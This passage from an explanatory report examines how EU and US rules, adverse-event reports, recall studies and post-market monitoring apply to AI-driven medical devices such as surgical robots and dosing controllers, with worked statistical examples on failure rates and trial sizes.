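The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must also develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, and evaluate the device clinically. An independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices.

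Rule 22 matters especially for learned controllers. It puts a therapeutic device in Class III, the highest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, and the regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. A pump that measured vancomycin in the blood and set its own dose would fit the rule well, and an autonomous surgical robot that decides from images where to cut might fit it too. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation in patients, and a formal proof would not remove that need.

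The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's review. Under Article 9, manufacturers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. This comes closer than any of the other texts to requiring a statistical safety claim, but manufacturers choose the threshold, and the Act does not mention a confidence level. A manufacturer could set a maximum failure rate of 1%, test 100 cases without a failure and report success, although the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 3%. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

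| Text | Status | Formal proof | Failure rate or confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on surgical robots | Draft; excludes autonomous robots | Not among the reported topics | None reported |
| FDA paper on generative AI | For discussion only | Not among the suggested methods | Open question |
| ISO 14971 | Standard | Optional evidence | Manufacturer sets acceptable risk |
| IEC 62304 | Standard | Optional; system tests still needed | None; assumes that software fails |
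| IEC 80601-2-77 | Standard | Optional evidence | None for a controller's decisions |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Optional evidence | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties for devices from August 2028 | Optional evidence | Manufacturer sets thresholds in advance |

### What surfaced after authorisation

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions before the manufacturer added AI to the system, and has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Many allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients*. In one case, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the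 surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after injuries to major arteries, and patients have sued.

The reports do not establish that AI caused any of these injuries, and the manufacturer disputes the link. TruDi doesn't move any tools, so it isn't a learned controller in the sense used here. It is still relevant because an autonomous robot would need the same position information. If a navigation system reports the wrong position, a surgeon may notice that the picture does not match the anatomy, but a robot might act on it, and a safety filter that used the same position would allow the movement.

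A study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 182 recalls to 60 AI-enabled devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the researchers suggest that the FDA's authorisation process may overlook early failures.

That reading is plausible, but the 43% does not prove it. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* cites the American Hospital Association's comment that FDA had authorised most AI devices within the previous three years. New devices have not been in use long enough to have late recalls. Suppose manufacturers recall devices at a constant rate, and researchers have followed half of a group for one year and the other half for three. Every 100 devices would then give 200 device-years, 100 of them first years, so half of the recalls would fall in the first year even though the devices were no worse at the start.

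#### Why reports cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, but reports to FDA don't include the number of uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons used a navigation system in 5,000 operations before an update and 70,000 after it. Seven reports before the update and 100 after it would both be about 0.14% of operations. If the number of operations had stayed at 5,000, the rate of reports would have risen about fourteenfold.

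Reports of device problems don't give a reliable count of failures. Staff may report one problem in 20 when a device attracts little attention and one in four after a lawsuit reaches the news. Seven reports before the lawsuit would then mean 140 problems, and 100 reports after it would mean 400, so reports would have risen about 14-fold while problems roughly tripled. Staff never report some failures, for example when the surgeon notices a wrong position and ignores it. A small number of reports therefore can't put an upper bound on the failure rate, whereas a small number of failures in a well-run trial can.

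Finally, a report shows only that an injury happened when the device was present. Surgeons sometimes puncture the skull base even when they aren't using a navigation system. If that happened in 1 in 1,000 sinus operations regardless of the equipment, 70,000 operations with a faultless system would still produce 70 such injuries.

To separate the system's effect from this background, researchers need to compare similar operations with and without the AI, in hospitals that record every case. They would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the injury rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A surge of reports is a good reason to start such a study and to bench-test the device immediately, but it can't replace the study.

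### Monitoring and planned updates

FDA has started to collect better data on AI-enabled devices, of which it has authorised more than 1,600. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track these devices in US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data, publish the results in an online tool and test selected devices itself. The announcement does not name any surgical robots, and ECRI can calculate failure rates only if the hospitals record how often the devices are used as well as the problems.

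The agency has acknowledged that testing on old data and fixed benchmarks, the main evidence for many AI devices, can't predict how the devices behave in changing clinical settings (Medical Device Network, 2025). Device manufacturers replied that existing quality controls are enough to monitor devices after authorisation.

The best argument for monitoring is that it covers far more patients than a trial. Surgeons performed over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* (2026). At that volume, a harm that occurs in one procedure in 10,000 would happen about 310 times a year, but a trial of 300 patients would almost certainly miss it.

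In the August paper, FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the software in one group of patients. The firm sells regulatory advice to device manufacturers, who would save money under such a change. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

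Accepting less evidence at the start and relying on monitoring afterwards is riskier for a surgical robot than for software that gives advice, because the faults that monitoring reveals injure patients directly. Suppose a robot injures 1% of patients, each injury takes four weeks to come to light, and hospitals use the robot for 500 operations a week. The first injury will probably happen within days, and by the time it comes to light, surgeons will have used the robot on about 2,000 more patients and injured about 20 of them. If a single hospital performed ten operations a week, only 40 more patients would be exposed. A regulator who accepts less evidence at the start should therefore limit how fast hospitals adopt the robot.

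Updates complicate monitoring further, since every retrained version starts with no record of its own. FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington, FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it the authority. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, notes that FDA has since issued final guidance on these plans. FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of such software. It has been a draft since January 2025, and its recommendations will not bind manufacturers even when it is final.

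Formal proof could be especially useful in these plans. A manufacturer of a dosing controller could commit to running the verifier on every retrained network and releasing only those that satisfy the dose condition for every allowed input. Running the verifier takes minutes or hours, whereas a new trial takes months. For a large surgical policy, the manufacturer could commit to keeping the proved safety filter unchanged and running new tests of whatever the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the retrained policy still recognises the bile duct.
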